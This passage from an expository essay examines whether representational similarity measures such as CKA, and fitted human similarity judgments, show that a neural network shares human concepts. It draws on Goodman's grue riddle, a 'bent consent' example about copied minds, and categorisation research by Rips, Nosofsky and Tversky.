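where x is the item's original position after centring, M is the average squared length of the centred representations, and D is their effective number of dimensions. For the four actions this gives 0.40. For an item of typical length among 10,000, with an effective dimension of 100, it gives 0.001. One displaced item out of thousands can therefore reduce the score almost to zero, although it has to move a long way.

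They tested a version of this on a vision network trained on small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier sorted 10,000 of the network's representations with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved a subset of the representations in a direction that didn't cross any of the classifier's boundaries. The CKA similarity between the original and altered sets fell to around zero, but one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 percent accuracy.

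High CKA scores were no more reliable. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs while making the CKA between its own layers as high or as low as possible. Accuracy went from 85.9 percent to 85.5 percent when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4 percent when they made them look different. It was also 85.5 percent when they made the table of CKA scores between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree. A plot of one altered network showed that training had pushed some items from a single class far away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest.

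These results mostly concern deliberate manipulation, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since many applications may never encounter such changes. The manipulated scores also compared layers of one network rather than a network with people. But the same study also found fairly high CKA without manipulation between the early layers of a trained network and those of an untrained one, even though their features looked very different and were not equally useful.

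### Which scores track behaviour

When similarity measures disagree, we can ask which best predicts what networks do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 17 sets of images, including ordinary photographs, sketches, silhouettes and distorted pictures. They fitted linear readouts to each model's representations, then compared the models' decisions on held-out images by their probabilities, their mistakes and which images each model got wrong.

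For each similarity measure, they calculated how well the similarity between pairs of models correlated with the similarity of their behaviour. The averages in the first version of the study were as follows.

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear predictivity (predicting one model's activations from the other's by ridge regression) | 0.26 |
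| CCA | 0.19 |

The order is roughly what we would expect from the invariances. Procrustes distance and CKA keep the geometry that penalised readouts depend on, while CCA and linear predictivity allow much more flexible matching.

The figures probably overstate how well similarity measures separate good models from each other. The comparison included untrained versions of four networks, which behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained models far better than CCA did, so some of its advantage may come from that easy distinction. Bo and colleagues also caution that they assumed one kind of readout, and that another could change the relationships between models.

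A correlation of 0.70 is useful for choosing a measure, but it can't replace testing because it leaves about half of the variation in behavioural similarity unexplained and doesn't show agreement on any particular image. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that one generally can't expect measures of representation and of function to correlate at all. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses two tests: whether a measure correlates with differences in prediction, and whether it can identify groups of models that researchers have deliberately made alike.

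Using several measures together helps somewhat. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a combined score was better than any single measure at recovering known groups of vision models and brain regions. But it also concluded that the separate scores are needed to work out which properties the systems share. Averaging a perfect RSA score with a CKA of 0.91, for example, would make the difference between the two squares harder to see.

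### Fitting a network to human choices

The studies above mostly compare networks with each other. Comparisons with people often add more freedom, because researchers fit a linear map to the network's representations before scoring them. If X contains the representations and W is the map, the fitted similarity matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ. Fitting W to predict human odd-one-out choices can stretch some directions, shrink others and remove still others.

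In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan tested whether the best fit after this step identifies the right model. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. With the full map, several networks predicted the choices almost as well as disagreement among people allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

The researchers then replaced the people with one of the fitted networks, so that they knew which network had made the choices. This network generated artificial choices with as much randomness as human ones. The researchers then fitted all 20 candidate networks from scratch, including the one that had generated the choices. If the method works, that network should predict new choices best.

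With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. With 100,000 the rate was still under 50 percent, and even with 4.2 million it didn't reach 80. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Adding ten more networks reduced the rate to about 70 percent. The errors weren't random, since one network was repeatedly the best match for choices that others had generated.

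Fitting makes different geometries more alike, and networks whose geometries changed a lot during fitting were harder to identify afterwards. This makes sense given the stretched-axis example, where two networks that differ only by a threefold stretch can reach the same fitted score because W can undo the stretch. Yet minimum-norm readouts of their original representations gave the new item opposite labels.

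A good fitted score is therefore evidence that a network contains the information needed to reproduce people's similarity judgments, but much weaker evidence that the network's own geometry is human-like. AligNet partly avoids this problem because its developers trained further models to reproduce the fitted similarities, so the new geometry is those models' own.

The simulations also made identification easier than it is with human data, because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate network is a human mind. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the models disagree, since these distinguish the models better than more images of the usual kind. They also found that restricting the map made networks easier to identify but worse at predicting people, so researchers who stopped fitting would lose predictive accuracy.

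### The same function with different similarities

A low similarity score doesn't mean two systems will disagree. In the stitching experiments described earlier, Almudévar and Ortega often found high functional similarity between layers with low representational similarity.

In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give an example in which four neurons encode directions on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction. Its response is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ.

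The offset doesn't affect how well the neurons encode direction, because a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly for every φ. But it does change the similarities between stimuli. Stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees have an inner product of sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. Two networks that encode direction equally well can therefore differ in whether they represent these stimuli as orthogonal or fairly similar.

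To see whether this happens in trained networks, they trained 1,000 autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character and estimated each network's offset. Among networks with the same number of active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the difference in offset grew (r = −0.91). Reconstruction error showed no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). In the circle model, if each neuron responds to the same range of directions, the effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added. But training can undo this. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions, and the similarities continued to drift.

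The equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry, meaning that rotating the stimulus rotates the correct answer. A task that gives particular directions a special meaning, such as telling horizontal from vertical, doesn't qualify. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also note that two representations can have equal similarity matrices for a finite set of stimuli without being equivalent over all stimuli.

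Their four-neuron model can illustrate both points. Suppose one network has an offset φ of 20 degrees and a second has an offset of 70. For stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the two similarity matrices are identical, because sin φ cos φ is 0.32 in both cases. Each network gets a minimum-norm readout, fitted with the stimuli at 0 and 180 degrees labelled horizontal (+1) and those at 90 and 270 labelled vertical (−1). A new stimulus at 45 degrees has similarities of 0.85, 0.71, 0.14 and 0 to the four labelled stimuli in the first network, and 0.71, 0.85, 0 and 0.14 in the second. The readouts score it +0.81 and −0.81, so the first network classifies it as horizontal and the second as vertical.

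## Grue-like concepts in a shared similarity space

A person and a network can agree on every similarity and every sampled label and still disagree about the cases those labels leave open. Nelson Goodman raised the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using emeralds as his example. He asked what makes a predicate projectible, meaning that its observed instances support applying it to unobserved things.

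### Goodman's riddle

An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. It does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald first examined after t is grue if it has always been blue.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) sets out the puzzle as two arguments of the same form. Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, these observations support "all emeralds are green". But all 1,000 emeralds are also grue, because they are green and people examined them before t. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. This second generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

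Goodman argued that grue can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He paired it with bleen, which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Green can then be defined as applying to grue things examined before t and to bleen things not examined before t, so for someone who grew up with grue and bleen, green would be the predicate whose definition mentions a time.

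Norton (2006) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* that the only new part of the riddle is the symmetry between green and grue. Philosophers had known since Hume that a pattern can continue in many ways. But swapping green with grue and blue with bleen turns each pair of definitions into the other, so any formal property that favours green has a counterpart that favours grue. This seems to show that no account of induction could prefer green.

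Goodman's solution relied on the history of language. People have projected "green" onto new cases often and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is better entrenched, and when two projections conflict, we should project the better entrenched predicate. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato objects that we can't easily tell when two past hypotheses count as the same one, or how much each successful use should count. He adds that entrenchment would favour an old theory patched with exceptions over a simple, accurate new one.

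### One geometry, two concepts of consent

A moral version of the riddle needs a concept that matches ours for every ordinary person but differs in some unfamiliar case. Suppose a hospital is planning a risky memory experiment. A human adult consents if she has agreed to take part and hasn't withdrawn. Now suppose a woman agrees and the hospital then copies her mind. The copy refuses, while the woman stands by her agreement. Most people would probably say that the copy has not consented.

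A copy's source is the mind it was copied from, and an uncopied mind is its own source. A mind "bent-consents" if its source has agreed and hasn't withdrawn. Consent and bent consent coincide for every human adult who has ever lived, but a copy that refuses still bent-consents if its source has agreed and hasn't withdrawn. Similarly, if two people merge and only one of them had agreed, someone who treats either source's agreement as binding would ignore the merged mind's refusal.

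We can represent each mind by its own answer and its source's answer, coding agreement as 1 and refusal as −1. Adults who agree are at (1, 1), adults who refuse are at (−1, −1), and the refusing copy is at (−1, 1). The readout w = (1, 0) gives consent and w = (0, 1) gives bent consent, both with b = 0. The two readouts give every adult the same score, but consent scores the copy −1 and bent consent scores it +1. Two judges with these readouts can share every similarity in the space, including the copy's similarity to each adult. No amount of similarity data can distinguish the judges, because the same similarities are compatible with any set of labels.

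This example has a counterpart to Goodman's symmetry. Swapping the two coordinates is a reflection, so it preserves all distances. The swap leaves every adult in place but turns consent into bent consent. Any criterion that uses only the space's geometry and the adults' labels must therefore rate the two concepts equally. For instance, the minimum-norm readout fitted to the adults is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the copy a score of exactly 0.

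Bent consent doesn't look artificially pieced together, as grue does. "Its source agreed" is about as short as "it agreed" and mentions no dates, so a ban on artificial-looking predicates might not exclude it. Entrenchment doesn't obviously help either. People have applied the word "consent" to adults countless times, but both rules fit all those uses.

### Quine's reply from similarity

A defender of the inference can grant that bent concepts are possible and deny that a creature with our sense of similarity would acquire them. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects the grue puzzle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". His argument has roughly four steps:

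1. Learning requires some stimuli to be more alike than others for the learner. After a reward for responding to a red circle, an animal will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli were equally alike, it could never form a habit.
2. Learners therefore need some spacing of qualities before they can learn anything, so a standard of similarity must be partly innate.
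3. A predicate is projectible if the things it applies to form a kind, and kinds depend on similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if both of the latter are grue.
4. Natural selection favoured a sense of similarity that fits regularities in nature, which helps to explain why our predictions often succeed.

The defender can then argue that a similarity match shows that both systems share a spacing, and that this leads them to project the same predicates. This version doesn't need step 4. Quine wanted to explain why our expectations about nature tend to come true, whereas the defender only has to show that a network will classify new cases as people do, whether or not people are right about them.

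This is a strong reply to grue itself. If two judges share our colour spacing and extend "green" by resemblance, neither will start applying it to blue emeralds at time t. The reply can also work for consent. Suppose the shared spacing gives a mind's own answer twice the weight, which puts the copy at (−2, 1). The copy is 2 away from adults who refuse, at (−2, −1), and 4 away from adults who agree, at (2, 1), so two judges who both go by the closer resemblance will say that it hasn't consented. With equal weights, however, the copy is 2 away from both groups, and the judges can't settle the case by resemblance.

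Step 3 is the hard one to establish for a network. It is essentially the premise that similarity governs how labels extend, which is hard to establish because a network with our spacing could still have a readout that follows the source's answer. People's spacing also changes. Quine says that a person's sense of similarity changes and "even turns multiple" with maturity, and that science later develops standards further removed from immediate impressions. A network could therefore match the spacing people use when they rate everyday actions but not the spacing they would use for a copied mind.

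Step 4 matters if we also want the shared verdict to be good. Selection could adapt our sense of similarity only to regularities our ancestors encountered, and they never encountered a copied mind.

### Gärdenfors's reply from convexity

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a more exact test of which predicates are natural. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, thinks that the riddle arises because logic treats all predicates alike, and that the distinction between green and grue has to come from below the level of language. His argument also has four steps:

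1. To observe something is to assign it a location in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, pitch, weight and time.
2. These dimensions have enough structure to make sense of one point lying between two others.
3. A natural property is a convex region of the space: if two points are in the region, so is everything between them.
4. Only properties that correspond to convex regions may be used in inductive inferences.

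Gärdenfors supports the link between concepts and convexity with a 1961 study of American English vowels by Fairbanks and Grubb. The first two formant frequencies are usually enough to identify a vowel. On a plot of those frequencies, the clearest examples of each vowel fill a convex area. He conjectures that this holds for vowels in every language, although languages divide the space differently.

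Grue fails the test in a space of wavelength and time of first examination. Green light has wavelengths of about 495 to 570 nanometres, and blue light about 450 to 495. An emerald of 540 nanometres that someone first examines a year before t is grue, and so is one of 470 nanometres first examined a year after t. The point halfway between them represents an emerald of 505 nanometres first examined at t. That emerald is green and nobody examined it before t, so it isn't grue.

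Convexity rules out grue and many other scattered concepts. It could also give the defender the flat boundary that the inference needs. If a concept and its complement are both convex, the boundary between them must be flat, apart from how we assign points on it. The defender could then use the earlier results about forced labels without assuming a linear readout.

But convexity gives no reason to prefer consent over bent consent. A linear readout gives any point between two others a weighted average of their scores, so if both scores are positive, the point's score is too. Every half-space is therefore convex, including the two that match on four safe actions but differ on the dangerous disclosure. Gärdenfors allows for this by calling convexity a necessary but perhaps not sufficient condition.

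A simulation by Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, also suggests that something besides convexity matters. They generated a million objects clustered around eight prototypes in a space with four qualities. For one set of categories, they cut the space into eight equal slices along a single quality. For the other, they grouped the sampled objects into eight clusters and assigned every point to the cluster with the nearest centre. With small samples, category frequencies in the sample were closer to those in the population when the categories followed the clusters, though this advantage faded as the sample grew. All the categories in both sets were convex, so convexity can't explain the difference.

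### Which dimensions does the space have?

Whether a concept is convex also depends on the dimensions of the space. In the earlier example of telling the truth or lying to a friend or a kidnapper, the two acceptable actions are at opposite corners of a square, and so are the two unacceptable ones. If "acceptable" and "unacceptable" were both convex, the centre of the square would belong to both, so at least one of these ordinary moral concepts fails the test. Both can pass if we add a dimension for how well each statement serves an innocent person's interests. A concept may therefore fail because the space lacks a dimension rather than because the concept is unnatural.

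Even grue becomes convex under the right change of coordinates. If we swap the positions of green and blue for everything not examined before t, grue things form a single band and green things are split between two.

A defender has a good answer to this trick if the two judges share the whole geometry. In Euclidean space, a point lies between two others exactly when its distances to them add up to the distance between them. Judges who share all distances therefore agree about which regions are convex, and neither can have secretly rearranged the colours. But a match on sampled items shows only that the judges share the distances among those items.

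New dimensions are harder to deal with. Gärdenfors describes learning them as a much more advanced kind of induction than forming a concept within an existing space. Young children don't distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height, and Newton had to separate mass from weight. In glasses of the same width, a liquid's height and volume rise together. Weight and mass also rise together for someone who has only lifted things in one place on Earth, so their experience doesn't settle whether "heavy" should track weight or mass on the Moon.

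In human adults, a mind's own answer and its source's answer coincide, so a network trained only on ordinary adults could use a single coordinate for both. Even if the network has a separate coordinate for each, both concepts are still convex half-spaces, so convexity does not rule out either one.

### Simplicity and the choice of metric

Which concept is simplest depends on vocabulary, if simplicity is taken literally. This is a problem for the defender, who might add that learners choose the simplest concept that fits. Scorzato (2025) shows how serious the problem is by inventing a symbol Ξ that abbreviates all of a theory's assumptions, so that the whole theory becomes Ξ = 0. This can be done for any theory, so by that standard all theories are equally short. "Grue" does the same on a smaller scale, since it abbreviates a rule and its exception as one word.

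Minimum-norm fitting avoids this problem by measuring the length of the weights instead of the length of a sentence, but its result depends on the metric, as the stretched-axis example showed. In the consent example, doubling the coordinate for a mind's own answer gives the copy a score of −0.6, while doubling the coordinate for its source's answer gives +0.6.

This dependence harms the defender less than it may seem to, because two judges who share the full geometry and both use the minimum-norm readout will still agree about the copy, whatever its score. Only an outsider who wants to know whether their verdict is correct has to ask whether the metric is right.

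But the defender has added a premise about how both judges learn. Similarity data doesn't show that people or networks classify with the shortest possible weights.

Putting simplicity into a Bayesian prior has a similar limit. Norton notes that we could give "all emeralds are grue" a very low prior probability. Suppose "all emeralds are green" starts out 99 times as likely. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that emeralds examined before t will be green, so the ratio stays at 99 to 1 however many of them we examine. The preference for green comes entirely from the prior. Two judges with the same prior will share this preference, but we would need evidence that they have the same prior.

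### Facts that break the symmetry

Norton thinks the riddle fails as a general argument against induction because the symmetry between green and grue is hard to maintain. The definitions are symmetric, but the rest of what we know usually isn't. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, which supports inferring that unexamined emeralds are green. There is no such regularity for grue-like properties to support inferring that they are grue.

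Someone could try to restore the symmetry by rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, so that every fact favouring green has a counterpart favouring grue. Norton replies that the two versions would then probably be the same theory in different notation. Any difference between them would be a fact that science could not express. We shouldn't expect an account of induction to choose between two descriptions of the same facts.

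Norton illustrates this with emeralds that come in left-handed and right-handed forms. A "reft-handed" emerald is right-handed if someone examines it before t and left-handed otherwise. In our world, we can take a glove that fits an emerald examined before t and use it to check whether a later one has the same handedness. To remove this evidence, Norton has to put each emerald in its own disconnected space, so that no glove can move between them and there is no fact about whether two emeralds have the same handedness. "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" then both mean only that every emerald has some handedness.

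Consent and bent consent differ on whether the hospital has the copy's consent, so they aren't two notations for the same facts. They are also symmetric only with respect to the two coordinates. The copy is the one who will undergo the experiment and bear its risks, and we ask for consent largely to protect whoever will be affected, which is a good reason to go by the copy's own answer. A language model that has read a lot about medical ethics may well have absorbed this reason.

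Norton gives the defender an answer to anyone who claims that grue makes every projection equally good. But he also thinks that inductive inferences get their justification from facts about their particular subject. On that view, the argument that a network will treat the copy as we do has to rest on what the network has learned about consent, and the similarity match for ordinary adults gives it little support.

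### Random samples

Thorn and Schurz find an asymmetry between green and grue in how people collect evidence. They assume a random sample and a stable domain, which means roughly that selecting an object doesn't change its intrinsic properties. In the usual example, whether an emerald is in the sample affects whether it is grue but not whether it is green.

Simulations drew samples of 100 objects from a population of 10,000. For an ordinary property, the average gap between its frequency in the sample and in the population was never more than about 0.04. The simulations also tested a grue-like property, which applies to sampled objects that have the ordinary property and unsampled objects that lack it. If every object in the population has the ordinary property, the grue-like property applies to all the sampled objects and no others. Its frequency is then 1 in the sample and 0.01 in the population,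 a gap of 0.99.

The ordinary property doesn't have to be natural. Thorn and Schurz get the same reliability for an arbitrary collection of objects, provided that the sampling is independent of the collection. The defender can therefore choose the property "the person and the network give this item the same verdict". If researchers test the person and the network on a large random sample, the rate of agreement should be about the same in the whole population, however strange either concept may be. This requires no similarity measurements, but researchers must keep the sampled labels out of the network's training, since otherwise the network might agree with people on an item only because the item was in the sample.

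The guarantee covers the rate of agreement, not particular cases. If refusing copies made up 1 percent of a population of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 36 percent of the time. Since nobody has copied a human mind, any sample drawn today would miss them.

Random sampling doesn't justify choosing a rule after seeing the data, either. Thorn and Schurz describe a device that takes any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Suppose we test 1,000 random inputs and find a rule that fits all the results. Another rule also fits them but gives the opposite answer for every untested input. Thorn and Schurz conclude that we may not project either rule unless we already have some idea of which rules the device is likely to follow. A developer who looks for the concept behind a network's labels faces much the same problem.

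### Scorzato's combination of complexity and measurement

Scorzato combines Gärdenfors's convexity with a measure of complexity. He considers convexity alone too strong a requirement because good theories use concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and the choice of metric for these is too arbitrary for convexity to mean much. He also considers it too weak, because an implausible theory, such as a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions, can still use only convex concepts.

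He requires convexity only of direct measurements, each of which should give a central value and one connected, convex range of error. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1°C, but a single reading can't be "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C". Suppose we examine an emerald very close to t and aren't sure whether it is before or after t. Our measurement of its colour has an ordinary margin of error, but in terms of grue and bleen the possible values split into two separate regions. So we can't measure grue directly without losing precision, and have to work it out from a colour and a time.

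Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest equivalent formulation. Equivalent formulations must have the same logical consequences and let us measure the same things with the same precision. This blocks the Ξ trick, because we generally can't measure Ξ directly with the required precision. Scientists should reject a theory if a rival is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better in one of these respects.

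He applies this to a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. Its supporters could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed residents and say that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as saying that people rarely lie. But to use the term throughout science without losing accuracy, they would have to ask the participants in every survey whether they had ever lived in Bielefeld.

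Of these proposals, Scorzato's probably gives the defender the best reason to prefer our concept of consent. The hospital only has to ask the copy to apply our concept, but to apply bent consent it also has to find out whether the mind is a copy, trace its source and ask the source. If the person and the network both prefer concepts that need fewer measurements, they have a reason to reject bent consent.

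But this depends on what we count as a direct measurement, and Scorzato accepts that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. Suppose a network learns about consent from hospital records, where it can measure only whether there is a signed form under the patient's name. The copy has the same name as the woman and was made after she signed. The network can apply bent consent by looking at the file once, but applying our concept would require asking the copy, which the records don't allow. Scorzato tests his criterion by checking whether it reproduces choices that scientists broadly agree on, but there are no similarly agreed verdicts about copied minds.

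## Why people's similarity judgments do not settle their category boundaries

Inferring shared concepts from matched similarities requires premise 3, that similarity governs how labels extend to new items. If people classify by something else, a network could match their similarity judgments for every item, sampled or new, and still have different category boundaries. Psychologists have tested the premise by asking people both what an object resembles and which category it belongs to.

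### Between a quarter and a pizza

In an experiment that Rips published in 1989, participants learned only one fact about an object, such as its diameter. In the best-known example, a circular object was 3 inches across, halfway between the size people gave for a US quarter (1 inch) and the size they gave for the smallest pizza (5 inches). One group said which category the object belonged to, and another said which category it was more similar to.

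According to the summary in Thibaut and Dupont's *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (2023), 63 percent of the people who classified the object put it in the category with the more variable size, such as pizzas. Of those who judged similarity, 69 percent found it more similar to the category with the fixed size, such as quarters.

Both answers make sense. The object is closer in size to quarters, because every quarter is 2 inches smaller than it and only the smallest pizzas are that close. But it is more likely to be a pizza, because the law fixes the size of a quarter and someone could make a 3-inch pizza.

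If diameter is the only coordinate, any cut-off between 1 and 5 inches classifies all the familiar quarters and pizzas correctly. The maximum-margin readout puts the cut-off at exactly 3 inches, so the 3-inch object scores zero. Most people's classifications imply a cut-off below 3 inches, but most people's similarity judgments would suggest one above it.

Smith and Sloman (1994) only partly reproduced this result. When they followed Rips's procedure closely, 67 percent of people classified the object with the variable category, but similarity judgments split evenly between the two categories. The two tasks still gave significantly different results, though there was no longer a majority who found the object more similar to the fixed category.

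Smith and Sloman also tried adding to the description that the object was silver coloured. With this detail, 77 percent classified it with the fixed category and 74 percent judged it more similar to that category, so the difference between the tasks disappeared. This happened even though the instructions encouraged people to classify by a rule. The original effect may therefore depend on people knowing almost nothing about the object, which is rare. Thibaut and Dupont object that a silver-coloured disc would also be a very odd pizza, so people may not have treated the description as they would a realistic one.

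To avoid such oddities, they taught 22 students two categories of invented shapes. Each shape had four legs, and their spacing always determined its category. In category A, one leg stood apart from the other three, and in category B, the legs formed two pairs. The top was much more noticeable but a less reliable guide to the category. Many A shapes had a mushroom-like top and many B shapes had an angular one, but the rest had tops that occurred in both categories.

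The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the typical top of the other. Each student classified these shapes and judged which category they resembled. Of 11 students who had never seen such a combination during training, 10 classified the shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the matching top. On a scale from 1 (the category that the legs indicated) to 7 (the other category), the 11 students' ratings averaged about 1.2 for membership and 5.7 for similarity.

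This is stronger evidence against premise 3 than the quarter and pizza example, because the same people judged both the similarity and the category of the same shapes. If a network reproduced these students' similarity judgments perfectly and classified by resemblance, it would get nearly all of the mixed shapes wrong by the students' own standards.

The other 11 students had seen one mixed shape in each category during training, and only 2 of them showed the split. Their average similarity rating was about 2.1, close to their classifications. Seeing two unusual examples was apparently enough to change what the students considered similar. The study was small, and its shapes were designed to make the noticeable feature misleading, so we can't infer from it how often the two judgments differ in ordinary life.

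### The same map with different attention

Rips took the split as evidence that people judge similarity and category membership by different processes. Thibaut and Dupont think people use the same process for both but sometimes apply it to different features. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky had already used a similar idea in a mathematical model, the generalized context model, in 1986.

The model assumes that people remember individual examples and compare each new item with all of them. It first calculates a distance between items i and j:

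d(i, j) = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …

Each term is the difference between the items on one dimension, multiplied by the attention that the person pays to that dimension. The attention weights are non-negative and sum to one. Similarity then decays exponentially with distance:

s(i, j) = exp(−c·d(i, j)),

where c sets how quickly it decays. Finally, the probability of putting item i in category A is the item's total similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to all remembered examples:

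P(A | i) = Σ s(i, a) / Σ s(i, j), with a ranging over members of A and j over all examples.

(Other versions use Euclidean distance, a different decay curve or a bias towards one category.)

Suppose two people are learning when it is acceptable to borrow things from a neighbour. Each case has two dimensions, how strongly the neighbour objects and how valuable the thing is. Both people know that borrowing a willing neighbour's umbrella, at (0, 0), is acceptable and that taking an unwilling neighbour's car, at (4, 4), isn't. The new case is borrowing an expensive camera from a slightly reluctant neighbour, at (1, 3). With c = 1, the model gives the following results.

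| Attention to objection, value | Distance from camera to umbrella | Distance from camera to car | Probability of "acceptable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |

Someone who mainly considers the neighbour's objection will probably accept the loan, and someone who mainly considers the camera's value will probably reject it. But the distance between the two labelled cases is 4 with any of these weights, so the two people's similarity judgments would match perfectly on the sample.

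Measuring the camera's similarity to the other two cases wouldn't necessarily help. Both people might weight the two dimensions equally when judging overall similarity, and change those weights only when deciding what is acceptable. Their similarity ratings would then agree for all three cases.

More labels can reduce the problem. Suppose both people also learn that borrowing a willing neighbour's car, at (0, 4), is acceptable. The camera is at distance 1 from this case whatever the weights. The probability of "acceptable" rises to 0.88 for the person who attends mainly to objection and to 0.67 for the person who attends mainly to value, so both now lean towards "acceptable".

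Good experimental evidence supports the model. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, had people identify 16 individual stimuli and used their confusions to place the stimuli on a map. The same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorisation tasks, but this accuracy depended heavily on allowing attention to change the similarities from task to task.

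This result supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which similarity governs classification once we know what a person is attending to. Quine's innate spacing of qualities could supply the map, but the attention weights also depend on the categories a person is trying to tell apart.

### Judgments that don't behave like distances

Even a single similarity task may not give a fixed set of distances. Distances have to be symmetric, and Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that similarity judgments often aren't. He gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. One group might rate how similar Poland is to the USSR, and the other how similar the USSR is to Poland. On average, people gave higher ratings when they compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

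The same thing happened in a task without ratings. When 32 people saw two letters flash up one after the other and had to say whether they were the same, they mistook a letter for one that contained it (such as F for E) 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.4 percent in the other direction.

Tversky explained these asymmetries by treating objects as sets of features rather than points. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, his contrast model gives

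S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β.

For example, suppose a small country and a large one share features worth 5, the small one has distinctive features worth 2, and the large one has distinctive features worth 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. The similarity of the large country to the small one is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

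A similarity matrix of inner products can't reproduce asymmetric similarity judgments, because K(x, y) always equals K(y, x). Researchers can average the judgments from the two orders, and Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. But people may classify a new case by comparing it to familiar examples, not the examples to it. If so, averaging removes information that matters for the boundary.

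Subtracting a similarity rating from the top of the scale can also give the wrong dissimilarity. In one of Tversky's experiments, 67 percent of one group judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70 percent of another group judged the two Germanies more different. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since similarity and difference ratings of 21 other pairs of countries correlated at −0.98.

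Tversky's best-known evidence shows that similarity judgments depend on the choices offered. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. He argued that Norway and Sweden form a Nordic group, which makes people notice what Austria shares with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

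A simpler explanation is that Norway takes votes from Sweden because the two are so alike, which doesn't require any change in how similar people think Austria is to Sweden. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, and classes its outcome as mixed. They found an average shift of 4.75 percentage points, but only 0.41 points remained after they removed the effect of votes moving between similar options, and that remainder wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that context changes similarity itself, though this doesn't affect the evidence of asymmetry.

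### Adding context to a network's similarities

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tests whether a network predicts people's choices better if the similarities it computes can change with context. The data come from an earlier study in which people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers combined the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones to make six triplets. In each triplet, they treated the rejected photograph as the odd one out and the central photograph as the context.

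In one example, the three photographs show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores context groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the central photograph shows a deer, people group the two pictures with animals and pick the canoe.

In the new model, the similarity of photographs i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are adjusted versions of the network's representations and A_c is a matrix that the model computes from the central photograph. The matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, much as attention weights do in Nosofsky's model, but it isn't limited to a fixed set of dimensions.

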